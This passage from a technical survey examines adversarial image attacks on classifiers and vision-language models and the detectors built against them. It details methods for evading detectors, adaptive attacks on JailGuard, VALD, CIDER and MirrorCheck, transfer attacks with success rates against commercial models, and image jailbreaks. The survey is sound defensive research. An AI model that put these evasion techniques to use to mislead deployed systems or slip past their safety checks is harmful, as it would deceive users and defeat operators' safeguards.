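Detectors for image classifiers used similar signals years earlier. Carlini and Wagner tested ten from seven papers and bypassed them all. Six were much less effective than reported even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them, because it was stronger than the attacks in the original tests. One detector that used the classifier's hidden layers had caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images.

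To attack with full knowledge, they merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class for "adversarial":

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each ordinary class i

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

Here Z contains the scores of the n ordinary classes, and D is positive when the detector raises an alarm. If the highest class score is positive, the extra class scores highest exactly when D is positive. So an attack that makes G choose a wrong ordinary class both fools the classifier and evades the detector. This attack completely defeated the hidden-layer detector. It required an average perturbation 34% larger, but people still could not see it.

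Another of the ten detectors used a kernel density score, like one version of GeoDetect. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases, so it looked more normal, even though the attacker had not tried to evade the detector. A third detector worked on handwritten digits, but only because the borders of those images are almost always black and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known intrinsic property separates attacked images from clean ones.

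The most durable of the ten detectors switched parts of the network off at random and measured how much the predictions varied. The first attack designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of attacked images. Carlini and Wagner then changed the loss to fool many random versions of the network at once, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed a perturbation five times as large, but the change was still imperceptible. If testing had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have seemed fairly robust.

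Evading a detector is a harder optimisation problem than fooling a classifier, because the attacker has two goals. The usual approach adds the two losses together with a fixed weight, as in the attack on GeoDetect. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. The search may use up the perturbation budget making an image look extremely normal to the detector while the classifier still gets it right. They propose choosing one goal at each step:

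1. If the classifier does not yet give the attacker's target class, take a step to fool the classifier.
2. Otherwise, take a step to lower the detector's score.
3. In the orthogonal version, first remove the part of the step that lies along the other goal's gradient, so that progress on one goal does not undo progress on the other.

With this method, they reduced the accuracy of classifiers protected by four newer detectors to zero, with AUCs below 50%. One detector's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the new attack succeeded every time at the same perturbation budget, with the false-positive rate set to 5%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also ran the version without step 3 on GeoDetect and call the detector robust to it, but they also use "robust" for the results in the table above.

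### Why strong detection claims are surprising

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector would provide a robust classifier at half the perturbation budget, even though a detector need not work out what the image really shows. A model with a detector counts as robust on an image x, up to a distance ε, if it classifies the clean image correctly without raising an alarm, and either classifies correctly or raises an alarm on every perturbed version within ε.

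Given such a model, a classifier for perturbations up to ε/2 works as follows:

1. Run the model on the incoming image x̂. If there is no alarm, return its class.
2. If there is an alarm, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that raises no alarm, and return that image's class.

The search always finds something, because the clean image x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and raises no alarm. Let x′ be the image it finds. By the triangle inequality,

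d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is within ε of the clean image and the detector does not flag it, which means the model must classify it correctly. For the same reason, a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

The constructed classifier may be far too slow to run, because no efficient method is known for searching every image within a given distance of x̂ when the detector is a neural network. A good detector therefore does not provide a practical robust classifier, and detection may still be easier than robust classification for models that must run quickly. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use unlimited computation at inference to make classifiers more robust. Robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data instead, since adversarially trained models can reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training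 images and still do much worse on new ones. His construction needs no extra training data, so a detector that implies a slow classifier more robust than any known should still arouse suspicion.

To check published claims, Tramèr uses a simple bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + FNR + clean error)

where FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of attacked images that the detector misses. The bound is valid only if the tested attack is close to the worst case. Of 14 detectors, 12 had published results that implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One claimed 75% on CIFAR-10 for L2 perturbations up to 2.9, which implies 75% classification accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier managed 30%. Most of the developers had never tried an attack aimed at the detector. Defences with mathematical guarantees, by contrast, fit the theorem closely. A certified detector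 reached 37% at 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

The same check applies to the newer VLM detectors. A single AUC usually cannot be converted into a robust accuracy, but GeoDetect's 100% AUC on CIFAR-10 can, because it means some threshold makes practically no errors. If that result held against every attack at 8/255, it would imply a classifier that loses no accuracy at 4/255, a perturbation size at which even DeltaCLIP lost 17 points.

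For the response-profile detector, suppose that CLIP misclassifies about 15% of clean CIFAR-10 images, as in the tests of *ATAC*. If the detector misses 7% of attacks and raises false alarms on 5% of clean images, the bound gives about 73% accuracy under attack at a budget of 10/255. This implies that a slow classifier could reach 73% accuracy under attack at 5/255, which would be remarkable for an unmodified CLIP encoder. If the detector instead catches 37% of attacks, as estimated for an informed attacker, the bound falls to 17%, which is much easier to believe.

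Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) criticise Tramèr's measure in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* because it does not penalise alarms on perturbed images. A car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to take over, and an attacker can disrupt a service by triggering alarms. They examined CCAT, a classifier that can reject images, on handwritten digits. It scored 75.5% by Tramèr's measure with perturbations of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected at least one version with a perturbation of at most 0.02.

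Chen and colleagues penalise each rejection, with the highest penalty for a clean image and a lower one as the perturbation grows. Their method combines adversarial training with rejection, and on CIFAR-10 its total loss was at least 7.3% lower than that of earlier methods.

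## Detecting attacked images by comparing several answers

A detector can also run the model several times and compare the answers. A perturbation's effect often depends on the exact pixel values, the question and the model. If the operator blurs the image, rewords the question or checks the answer in another way, the attack may fail to change some of the answers, which will then differ from the rest. Answers about a clean image should stay much the same. Several of these methods need no access to the model's weights or gradients, so operators can also use them with models available only through an API.

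### Answers to altered copies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, apply this idea to attacks on both images and text. For an image, JailGuard works as follows:

1. Make eight copies, and rotate, blur or reduce the colour depth of each at random.
2. Get the model's answer to every copy, and convert each answer into a vector.
3. Compute the cosine similarity Sᵢₖ between answers i and k, and divide each row by its sum: Qᵢ(k) = Sᵢₖ / Σₘ Sᵢₘ. The resulting list describes how answer i relates to all the answers.
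4. For every pair of answers, compute the divergence Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) log(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k)). Raise an alarm if any value reaches 0.025.

A single differing answer can trigger JailGuard's alarm. If seven answers are identical, the eighth triggers it when its similarity to them falls below about 0.72. JailGuard also raises an alarm when the model refuses every copy, because the refusals agree and measuring divergence alone would miss the attack.

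### VALD's four stages

JailGuard needs eight answers for every image, even if nearly all are clean. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) starts with a check that takes less compute. It makes ten copies of the image, altered with large crops, masked pixels, blur or JPEG compression, and runs them through the vision encoder in one batch. If the copies' embeddings are similar enough to the original's on average, VALD returns the LVLM's ordinary answer. The alterations have to be fairly strong, because the embeddings of attacked images are unusually stable under weak noise.

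If the image fails this check, the LVLM also answers the question for each of the ten copies. VALD compares the answers with JailGuard's divergence measure and returns the original answer if they agree. If they disagree, the language model Gemma 3 27B writes a new answer using only the text of the existing ones. Its instructions are to keep what several answers mention, drop what only one mentions, and treat the answer for the unaltered image with caution. In one example, the attacked image produced a caption about a coconut beauty product, while most captions of the copies described a wooden bench in the snow. Gemma kept the bench and dropped a bird that appeared in only a few captions.

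The table shows where clean images leave the process when the LVLM is LLaVA-1.5 or MiniGPT-v2. The times are for LLaVA.

| Stage | Clean images that stop here | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compare embeddings | about 95% | 1.9 s, including the ordinary answer |
| Answer for ten copies | none | 18.0 s |
| Compare answers | 0.5–1% | 0.2 s |
| Reconcile answers | the remaining 4–5% | 2.8 s |

The developers set the threshold to pass 95% of clean images. Comparing answers saves little time, because it clears at most a fifth of the clean images that reach it. Those images still take the 18 seconds of extra answers and skip only the last 2.8 seconds. If almost all images are clean, the average time is about 3 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds without a defence.

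Kadvil and colleagues tested captions of 1,000 COCO photographs under three attacks at 16/255, scoring each caption by its similarity to a human one. LLaVA scored 0.72 on clean images and 0.27–0.44 under attack, and VALD raised the attacked scores to 0.67–0.72. For Qwen3-VL-4B, VALD raised them from 0.48–0.57 to about 0.70. SmoothVLM, the voting defence described earlier, reached 0.65–0.68 on LLaVA but took 52.7 seconds per image. LLaVA with a FARE encoder scored 0.52–0.59, though the attack budget was four times the one used to train FARE.

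### Denoising the image or drawing it again

In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) present CIDER, which detects image perturbations that make a model comply with harmful requests. These perturbations tend to move the image's embedding towards that of the request. CIDER uses LLaVA's encoders to measure the similarity between the two embeddings, then measures it again at intervals as a diffusion model removes noise from the image. If the similarity drops enough, CIDER flags the image and the model refuses the request.

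CIDER reduced compliance with harmful requests from 60% to zero on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. The test had 800 pairs of requests and images, but apparently only five different attacked images, so it is weak evidence of how well CIDER would detect new ones.

On the same pairs, JailGuard's detection rate ranged from 32% with InstructBLIP to 94% with GPT-4V. JailGuard relies on the model refusing some of the altered copies, but a model with weak safety training may comply every time. GPT-4V's high rate may come partly from requests it would refuse with any image, since JailGuard counts unanimous refusal as an attack.

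*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) captions the incoming image, gives the caption to an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, and compares the embeddings of the original and generated images. If an attack has caused a dog to be captioned as a fire hydrant, the generator draws a fire hydrant, which should not resemble the original. Another version picks the generator and the comparison encoders at random and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights.

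MirrorCheck's results depend heavily on the captioning model. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the randomised version classified 94% to 99% of images correctly for BLIP-2 but only 67% for MiniGPT-4. Fares and colleagues adapted CIDER and JailGuard to these attacks, and both classified 85% correctly for MiniGPT-4.

### Rewording the question

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) varies the question and keeps the image the same. A language model rewords the user's question five times and splits each version into three simple questions about visible facts. The LVLM answers all 15, the language model combines each group of three into one answer, and a majority vote over the five decides the final answer. In one example, LLaVA under attack chose "jeans" over "t shirt" as the main object, and questions about the type of garment and its position reversed the choice. PDA always returns an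 answer and does not flag images as attacked.

A PGD attack at 2/255 lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 from 86.2% to 44.5%, and PDA raised it to 75.4%. On ImageNet-D, a set of synthetic pictures of objects, PDA raised accuracy under attack from 24.8% to 57.0%. It also raised accuracy on clean ImageNet-D images from 62.5% to 75.8%, so part of the gain under attack comes from better answers in general.

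Rewording alone does very little. An earlier method that votes over ten paraphrases reached only 45.2% on attacked VQAv2 images. Splitting the question and combining the evidence seem to matter much more, but they require 15 LVLM answers and about 22 calls to the language model. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, they raised the time per image from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds. A version that only votes over five reworded multiple-choice questions took 5.5 seconds and did nearly as well on ImageNet-D. JPEG compression reached 68% on VQAv2 by itself and 77% combined with PDA, so compression is probably worth trying first.

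### Harmless images that raise alarms

The table compares how the four detectors perform against attackers who do not try to evade them. The attacks and models differ, so the rates cannot be used to rank the detectors. MirrorCheck's figures are for the version with fixed encoders.

| Detector | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 88% | 21% | 8 LVLM answers, 8–9 times the usual time |
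| VALD | 91–100% | 4–7% | 10 encoder passes; for suspicious images, also 10 LVLM answers and usually 1 language-model call |
| CIDER | 80–94% | 5% by design | denoising, about 1 s |
| MirrorCheck | 78–91% | 9–22% | 1 generated image and several encoders, about 15 s |

The attacks used to test JailGuard on MiniGPT-4 were 200 perturbed images and 200 images with harmful words written in them. JailGuard's published precision of 74% implies that it also flagged 124 of 600 ordinary images, a false-alarm rate of about 21%. When 95% of the images were clean, only about 57% of the images VALD flagged had been attacked.

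The alterations themselves can make answers disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that most of JailGuard's errors occurred on inputs it would have classified correctly using a single type of alteration. Mixing alterations caused harmless answers to diverge. Crops can also cut an object in half. VALD captioned a photograph of two motorcycles as showing three because the LVLM described an extra one in most of the altered copies, possibly mistaking the edge of a car for a motorcycle. VALD's thresholds also depend on the kind of picture. With thresholds set on COCO, it flagged more clean images from Flickr8k, another set of captioned photographs.

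An ambiguous picture or an open question may have several correct answers, so differing answers can cause false alarms. A model asked what is happening in a busy street may mention the market in one answer and a bus in the next. A question with a short, definite answer should cause fewer of these false alarms. MirrorCheck has a related problem because a caption omits most of a picture and the generator has to fill in the rest. A page of small print would be especially hard to redraw from a short caption. On UniDiffuser, with one encoder, the similarity between clean images and their redrawn versions averaged 0.72 but fell as low as 0.24. The similarity for attacked images averaged 0.41 but reached 0.87, so no threshold separates the two groups.

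Small text also makes the comparison of answers less reliable. Even without an attack, blur may cause the model to read an invoice total of 1,480 as 1,430 in one copy and 1,460 in another. A detector that compares sentence embeddings might miss this disagreement, because the embeddings of the two answers would be almost identical. It could miss an attack that changes a single digit for the same reason.

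CIDER's false-alarm rate on ordinary use is probably far above 5%. The developers set its threshold using clean images paired with harmful requests, which usually have nothing to do with the picture. An ordinary question often describes what the picture shows, so removing detail from the picture may lower the similarity between the two more. On MM-Vet, a test of everyday vision tasks, CIDER's refusals lowered performance by about 30%. Most of the loss was in recognition, knowledge and language generation, while performance on reading text hardly fell.

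### What an informed attacker must achieve

An attacker who knows that the defence compares answers needs a perturbation that produces the same false answer each time. If the defence compares answers across altered copies of the image, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT) to search for such a perturbation. If the search succeeds, the model gives the attacker's answer for every copy. The detector then finds no disagreement, and a model that reconciles the answers will confirm the false one.

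M-Attack, one of the three attacks used to test VALD, includes random crops in its optimisation. When Kadvil and colleagues used only crops in the defence, the caption score under M-Attack was 0.359, no better than the 0.360 without any defence. With the full mixture of alterations, the score was 0.673. They take this as evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks, but M-Attack was not designed against the blur, masking and compression in that mixture. VALD also stops examining an image once its embeddings pass the first check, so an attacker could optimise for a wrong answer and stable embeddings at the same time. The attack that avoided ATAC's trigger worked in much the same way.

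Fares and colleagues argue that an attacker trying to evade MirrorCheck has conflicting goals, because the caption must be false while the picture generated from it must resemble the attacked image. However, the two images only have to look similar to the encoders that compare them, and the attack can fool those too. When MirrorCheck used one CLIP encoder against a transfer attack on UniDiffuser, attacked images matched their redrawn versions better than clean ones did (0.81 against 0.75), probably because the attack had moved their embeddings in that encoder towards a picture of the false caption. The detector flagged 37% of attacked images and 64% of clean ones.

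They also tested attacks designed to evade MirrorCheck. The caption is discrete text, which blocks gradients, so they trained a small network to connect the captioning model's features directly to the generator. Against one such attack, tested on ten pairs of images and targets, the randomised detector stayed above 98% accuracy when it used seven or more encoders. An attack with a different loss was more successful. When the detector used a single encoder that the attacker knew, accuracy fell to 55%, or to 50% with noise in the encoder's weights, which is no better than guessing. With five known encoders, accuracy was 75% without the noise and 85% with it. Evading the detector also made the captions match the attacker's target less closely. Keeping the encoders secret seems to provide much of the protection, since accuracy was 90% when the attacker had to substitute another encoder for the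 single one in use.

To defeat PDA, a perturbation must work for many questions at once. Xu, Luo and Liu averaged the attack over paraphrases, over the simpler questions, or over both, and accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 75% to 72%, 70% and 74% respectively. Averaging over both lowered accuracy least, although with a good search it should have done at least as well as the others. Their ordinary PGD attack was also weak. Even at 8/255 it left undefended LLaVA with 39% accuracy, far more than the attack of Schlarmann and colleagues left at 2/255. An attack on the vision encoder alone would be a better test, because it distorts the evidence for all 15 simple questions at once.

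There is less evidence for the other two detectors. Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on JailGuard with text inputs only. They padded harmful prompts with frequent words to mislead the step that selects important sentences, which lowered detection by up to 6 points. Xu, Qi and colleagues report no adaptive attack on CIDER. Its score is a difference between cosine similarities, so an attacker could add it to the loss and optimise through the denoiser. In this setting the attacker also writes the request and could reword it to reduce the drop in similarity.

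### After an alarm

Refusing is the simplest response, and it suits harmful requests, where a correct refusal usually affects only the attacker. But it harms honest users whose images raise false alarms, as CIDER's lower score on MM-Vet shows. Attackers may also learn from refusals which images trigger the detector, and use this to adjust their next attempt.

Instead, the operator can process the image again. Xu, Qi and colleagues tried answering from the denoised image when CIDER raised an alarm. This restored almost all the lost performance on ordinary tasks but greatly weakened the defence, because models still complied with many harmful requests when given denoised images. Reprocessing works better against wrong captions. When Kadvil and colleagues applied VALD's last stage to every image, LLaVA's score on clean images rose slightly, from 0.722 to 0.733. A false alarm therefore adds about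 21 seconds but does not usually make the caption worse. VALD is designed for misleading descriptions, so these results do not show that it would stop harmful answers.

A human reviewer usually cannot see the perturbation but can check whether the answer matches the image. This makes review useful when an error would be serious, for instance before an agent spends money or a hospital acts on an X-ray reading. Review is hard to do at scale, because a false-alarm rate of 4% on a million clean images would produce 40,000 reviews, or about 330 hours of work at 30 seconds each. An operator could reduce the number of reviews by reprocessing every flagged image first and asking a person only when the new answer contradicts the original one.

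## Defences when the attacker can only use a substitute model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models secret, so outside attackers are left with transfer attacks, which are computed on a public substitute, or surrogate, model. Secrecy is therefore itself a defence, and how much it protects a model depends on how much that model has in common with public ones.

### Why perturbations transfer

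The linear example from the start also explains transfer. Suppose the surrogate and the target each compute a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights of equal size but partly different signs. The attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that suits the surrogate. If the target's weight has the same sign for a share p of the values, the target's score changes by

(2p − 1) · ε · Σ|wᵢ|

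With p = 0.55, the attacker gets 10% of the white-box effect, or 0.24 instead of 2.4 at a budget of 4/255. That is still about 39 times the typical effect of random noise. A perturbation can therefore have some effect on both models even if they agree only slightly more often than chance.

Image encoders respond similarly to images because they are trained on similar photographs to recognise similar things. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate's gradient as the sum of a part that other encoders share and a part specific to that surrogate. Averaging the gradients μ + ξₖ of n surrogates keeps the shared part μ and, when the specific parts ξₖ are independent, divides their variance by n. With one small CLIP encoder as the surrogate, the paper's attack succeeded on 6% of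 images with GPT-5.4, 14% with Gemini 3 Flash and 23% with Claude Opus 4.6. With three CLIP encoders, it succeeded on 43%, 55% and 82%.

Transferable perturbations also tend to contain recognisable content. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, which presents the M-Attack-V2 attack, notes that successful perturbations show clearer shapes from the picture the attacker wants the model to describe. In an example from *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a model captioned an attacked image as a sailboat mast "faintly overlayed with a distorted cityscape". Such faint shapes can mislead an encoder the attacker has never seen.

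Attacks transfer better when the surrogate is closer to the target. *Pushing the Frontier* compared three pairs of surrogates, each pair cutting the image into patches of a different size. Against Claude 3.7, two CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches succeeded 70% of the time, while the pairs with 16-pixel and 14-pixel patches succeeded 16% and 6% of the time. Against GPT-4o, the 32-pixel pair had the lowest success rate, at 79%, and the other two reached about 95%. Claude 3.7's encoder may resemble the 32-pixel encoders, but its design is secret. An unusual encoder gives some protection, which the attacker can reduce by adding more varied surrogates.

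### When two models share an encoder

LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo use the same CLIP encoder with different language models. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked COCO photographs at 4/255 using one model and tested them on the other. They then replaced the tested model's encoder with a version fine-tuned on attacked images. The table gives caption scores (CIDEr).

| Perturbation computed on | Target | Clean images, original encoder | Attacked, original encoder | Attacked, TeCoA-4 | Attacked, FARE-4 |
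|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | 115.5 | 25.5 | 93.5 | 108.8 |
| LLaVA | OpenFlamingo | 79.7 | 8.3 | 65.0 | 75.7 |

With the original encoder, the attacker did most of the damage of a white-box attack without using the target's language model. With FARE-4, the transferred perturbations had no measurable effect. LLaVA with FARE-4 scored 108.8 under attack and 102.4 on clean images, probably because the clean score covers the whole dataset and the attacked score covers only a sample of 500 photographs.

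This test favours the defence, because the attacker computed every perturbation on the original CLIP encoder, which the operator had already replaced. FARE's weights are public, so an attacker who suspects that a product uses them can compute the perturbation on FARE. That attacker is then in much the same position as the one who used OpenFlamingo against an undefended LLaVA. Fine-tuning a private encoder would therefore be safer than downloading a public one, though perturbations computed on FARE might still transfer to the private encoder.

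### Success rates against commercial models

Recent attacks start from an ordinary photograph and a target picture, and change the photograph until several public encoders give it an embedding close to the target's. To score the result, researchers usually ask the commercial model to describe both the attacked photograph and the target picture. A judge, itself a language model, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the rating passes a threshold. (Huang and colleagues compare the description with a target text instead.)

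The table gives results at 16/255. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7 come from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), which presents PRAF-Attack.

| Target model | Success (%) | Threshold | Image pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 0.3 | 200 | Huang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 | 86 | 0.3 | 200 | Huang and colleagues |
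| GPT-5.4 | 44.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8 | 0.5 | 1,000 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8 | 0.5 | 1,000 | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 0.5 | 1,000 | *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs* |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2 | 0.5 | 1,000 | *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs* |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 0.3 | 1,000 | *Pushing the Frontier* |
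| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 0.3 | 1,000 | *Pushing the Frontier* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 0.3 | 1,000 | *Pushing the Frontier* |
| Grok 4.7 | 97 | 0.3 | 1,000 | *Pushing the Frontier* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 0.3 | 100 | *Pushing the Frontier* |

The success rate of the attack by Yuan and colleagues depends heavily on the threshold. The judge's instructions define ratings of 0.3 to 0.5 as related but not highly similar, and 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with missing details or a different perspective.

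| Threshold | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4 | 84.4 | 94.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 76.8 |
| 0.7 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 12.1 |

Attackers who only have a substitute model can often change the subject of a description but seldom control its details. Their success rates may understate the harm, because a description that doesn't match the attacker's target can still be wrong.

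A success rate should also come with a baseline for unattacked images, to show how often the judge finds a match by chance. AttackVLM, an old attack, is a rough substitute because it barely works on commercial models. At a threshold of 0.3, it scored between 3% and 11% on 11 models tested by Yuan and colleagues, but 54% on the open model Gemma 3. At 0.9, it still scored 10% on Gemma, slightly more than their own attack. This suggests a scoring problem with Gemma, so Gemma's results are weak evidence about transfer.

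Small samples add more uncertainty. *Pushing the Frontier* reports two success rates for M-Attack-V2 against GPT-6 Luna on 100 image pairs, 76% in one table and 58% in another, with apparently the same settings. On 1,000 pairs, the rate was 61%.

Attackers may be able to prepare an adversarial image without querying the target model. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes an attack that covers parts of an image, records how a model's description changes, and concentrates the perturbation on the parts that most affect the description. Across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack's success rate was up to 97% using the target's own descriptions and up to 93% using an open model's. An operator who watches for suspicious series of queries would see no sign of the open-model version until the finished image arrived.

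### Budget and visibility

The usual budget in this work is 16/255, which is more visible than 4/255. In a second visibility test in *Pushing the Frontier*, participants who knew that some images were perturbed identified 42% of those attacked at 16/255 and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean images. At 8/255, they identified 27% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 7% of the clean ones.

Attack success falls quickly with smaller budgets. The column for Yuan and colleagues shows the average across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at a threshold of 0.5, and the other columns use M-Attack-V2 at a threshold of 0.3.

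| Budget | Average of three models, Yuan and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0 | 13 | 20 | 20 | 57 |
| 8/255 | 28.3 | 44 | 51 | 69 | 98 |
| 16/255 | 60.0 | 68 | 64 | 94 | 100 |
| 32/255 | 80.0 | – | – | – | – |

White-box attacks with perturbations of 4/255 are highly effective against undefended open models. At the same perturbation size, secrecy still protects these commercial models, except Grok 4.7, from attacks that redirect their descriptions.

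### Newer models and reasoning

Newer models are not consistently harder to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs* tested two generations of models from each developer in the same way. PRAF-Attack's success rate fell from 92.5% on GPT-4o to 60.8% on GPT-5.4 and from 81.3% on Gemini 2.5 to 70.2% on Gemini 3.1, but rose from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Over a longer period, M-Attack-V2's success rate also rose on Claude, from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and fell on GPT, from 99% on GPT-4o to 60% on GPT-6 Astra. The judges and settings changed between the older and newer tests, but the 30-point rise for Claude is hard to attribute to those changes alone.

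The lower rates for GPT-6 may partly reflect the choice of surrogates. Adding two encoders from outside the CLIP family, DINOv2 and the one in InternVL3-1B, raised M-Attack-V2's success rate on 100 pairs from 60% to 73% for GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A model may therefore seem robust only because it differs from the encoders that attackers have tried.

Longer reasoning does little to stop these attacks. When Yuan and colleagues turned on thinking modes in GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate changed by less than three percentage points for each model. OpenAI's o3 can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons, but M-Attack-V2 still succeeded against it in 98% of cases. In one example, o3 inspected the centre of the picture after flagging it as uncertain, but its answer stayed close to the attacker's target. The encoder had already supplied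 misleading features, and reasoning about them did not recover the original content.

### Why image jailbreaks transfer poorly

Attacks meant to make models comply with harmful requests have transferred much less well. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) optimised images for this purpose and tested them on more than 40 open VLMs. The images worked on the models used to compute them but had little or no effect on others, even when two models shared a vision encoder or language model. Transfer partly succeeded only between near-identical models, such as different checkpoints from one training run. Optimising the images against a larger group of models very similar to the target improved transfer.

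These results are consistent with the high rates for false descriptions if the two attacks rely on different parts of the model. To cause a false description, the attacker moves the image's features towards those of another real picture. Most encoders represent that picture's content in some form, and the language model then describes it as it would any other image. To cause compliance, the features must make the language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. There may be no ordinary picture with that effect, so the optimiser finds unusual features that work on one pairing of encoder and language model and probably have little effect on another.

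The same distinction explains why sharing an encoder helped so much between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA but not in the jailbreak study. Schlarmann and colleagues needed only a wrong caption, whatever it said, and a badly displaced embedding produces one in almost any language model. Secrecy therefore seems to protect a model's refusals better than its descriptions. However, the jailbreak study covers only one type of optimisation, and attacks on descriptions improved sharply once researchers changed the objective and combined several surrogates.

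### JPEG, cropping, blur and purification

Two of the attack papers also processed the finished images before sending them to commercial models. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent. The results for the three newer models come from Yuan and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.5. Those for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 come from *Pushing the Frontier*, which used a threshold of 0.3. Each result is based on 100 image pairs.

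| Processing | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 55 | 82 | 99 | 97 | 67 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 48 | 55 | 80 | 97 | 82 | 68 |
| Crop to 90%, then enlarge | 59 | 63 | 83 | – | – | – |
| Blur, σ = 0.5 pixels | 3 | 22 | 29 | – | – | – |
| DiffPure, t = 25 | – | – | – | 72 | 56 | 20 |
| DiffPure, t = 75 | – | – | – | 7 | 8 | 6 |

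JPEG compression has almost no effect here, apart from a 15-point drop on Gemini 2.5, yet compression at quality 90 nearly eliminated the white-box attack on Qwen-VL described earlier. The difference makes sense because a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values rarely survives the move to another encoder, which may resize the image and cut it into different patches. An attack that works on an unknown encoder is therefore likely to tolerate other alterations too. Attackers also build in this tolerance. Both attacks optimise over random crops, so cropping gives no protection, and on GPT-5.4 it helped the attacker. Yuan and colleagues also weaken the fine patterns in the gradient before each step.

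The strong effect of blur is therefore surprising. With σ = 0.5, the original pixel still has about 62% of the weight in each new pixel. This blur reduces a one-pixel checkerboard to a third of its strength but leaves stripes that repeat every eight pixels at about 94%. The attack may still depend on fine patterns, since taking the sign of a smooth gradient creates sharp edges. But JPEG at quality 75 should also remove many fine patterns, and it had no such effect. A light blur takes almost no computation, but the evidence for it here is one experiment with 100 images, so operators should test it on their own models before relying on it.

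DiffPure's results depend on how much noise it adds. If t counts steps out of 1,000 on the common noise schedule described earlier, the noise relative to the image is about 12/255 at t = 25, less than the perturbation's maximum of 16/255, and about 33/255 at t = 75. At t = 75 the attack almost disappears. *Pushing the Frontier* says that purification at this level comes close to regenerating the image.

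Both experiments measure only how well the description matches the attacker's target, so a description that counts as a failed attack could still be wrong. Both also assume that the attacker ignores the defence. An attacker without the target model's weights may still guess the preprocessing, and can put the same blur or a public diffusion model in front of the surrogates.

### Corrections and detectors

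Results under untargeted PGD are a poor guide to how well inference-time corrections such as TTC and ATAC work against substitute-model attacks. The attacks on commercial models push an image towards a chosen picture, which reveals less about the right answer than pushing it away from the correct class. ATAC did much worse when the attacker chose a target class.

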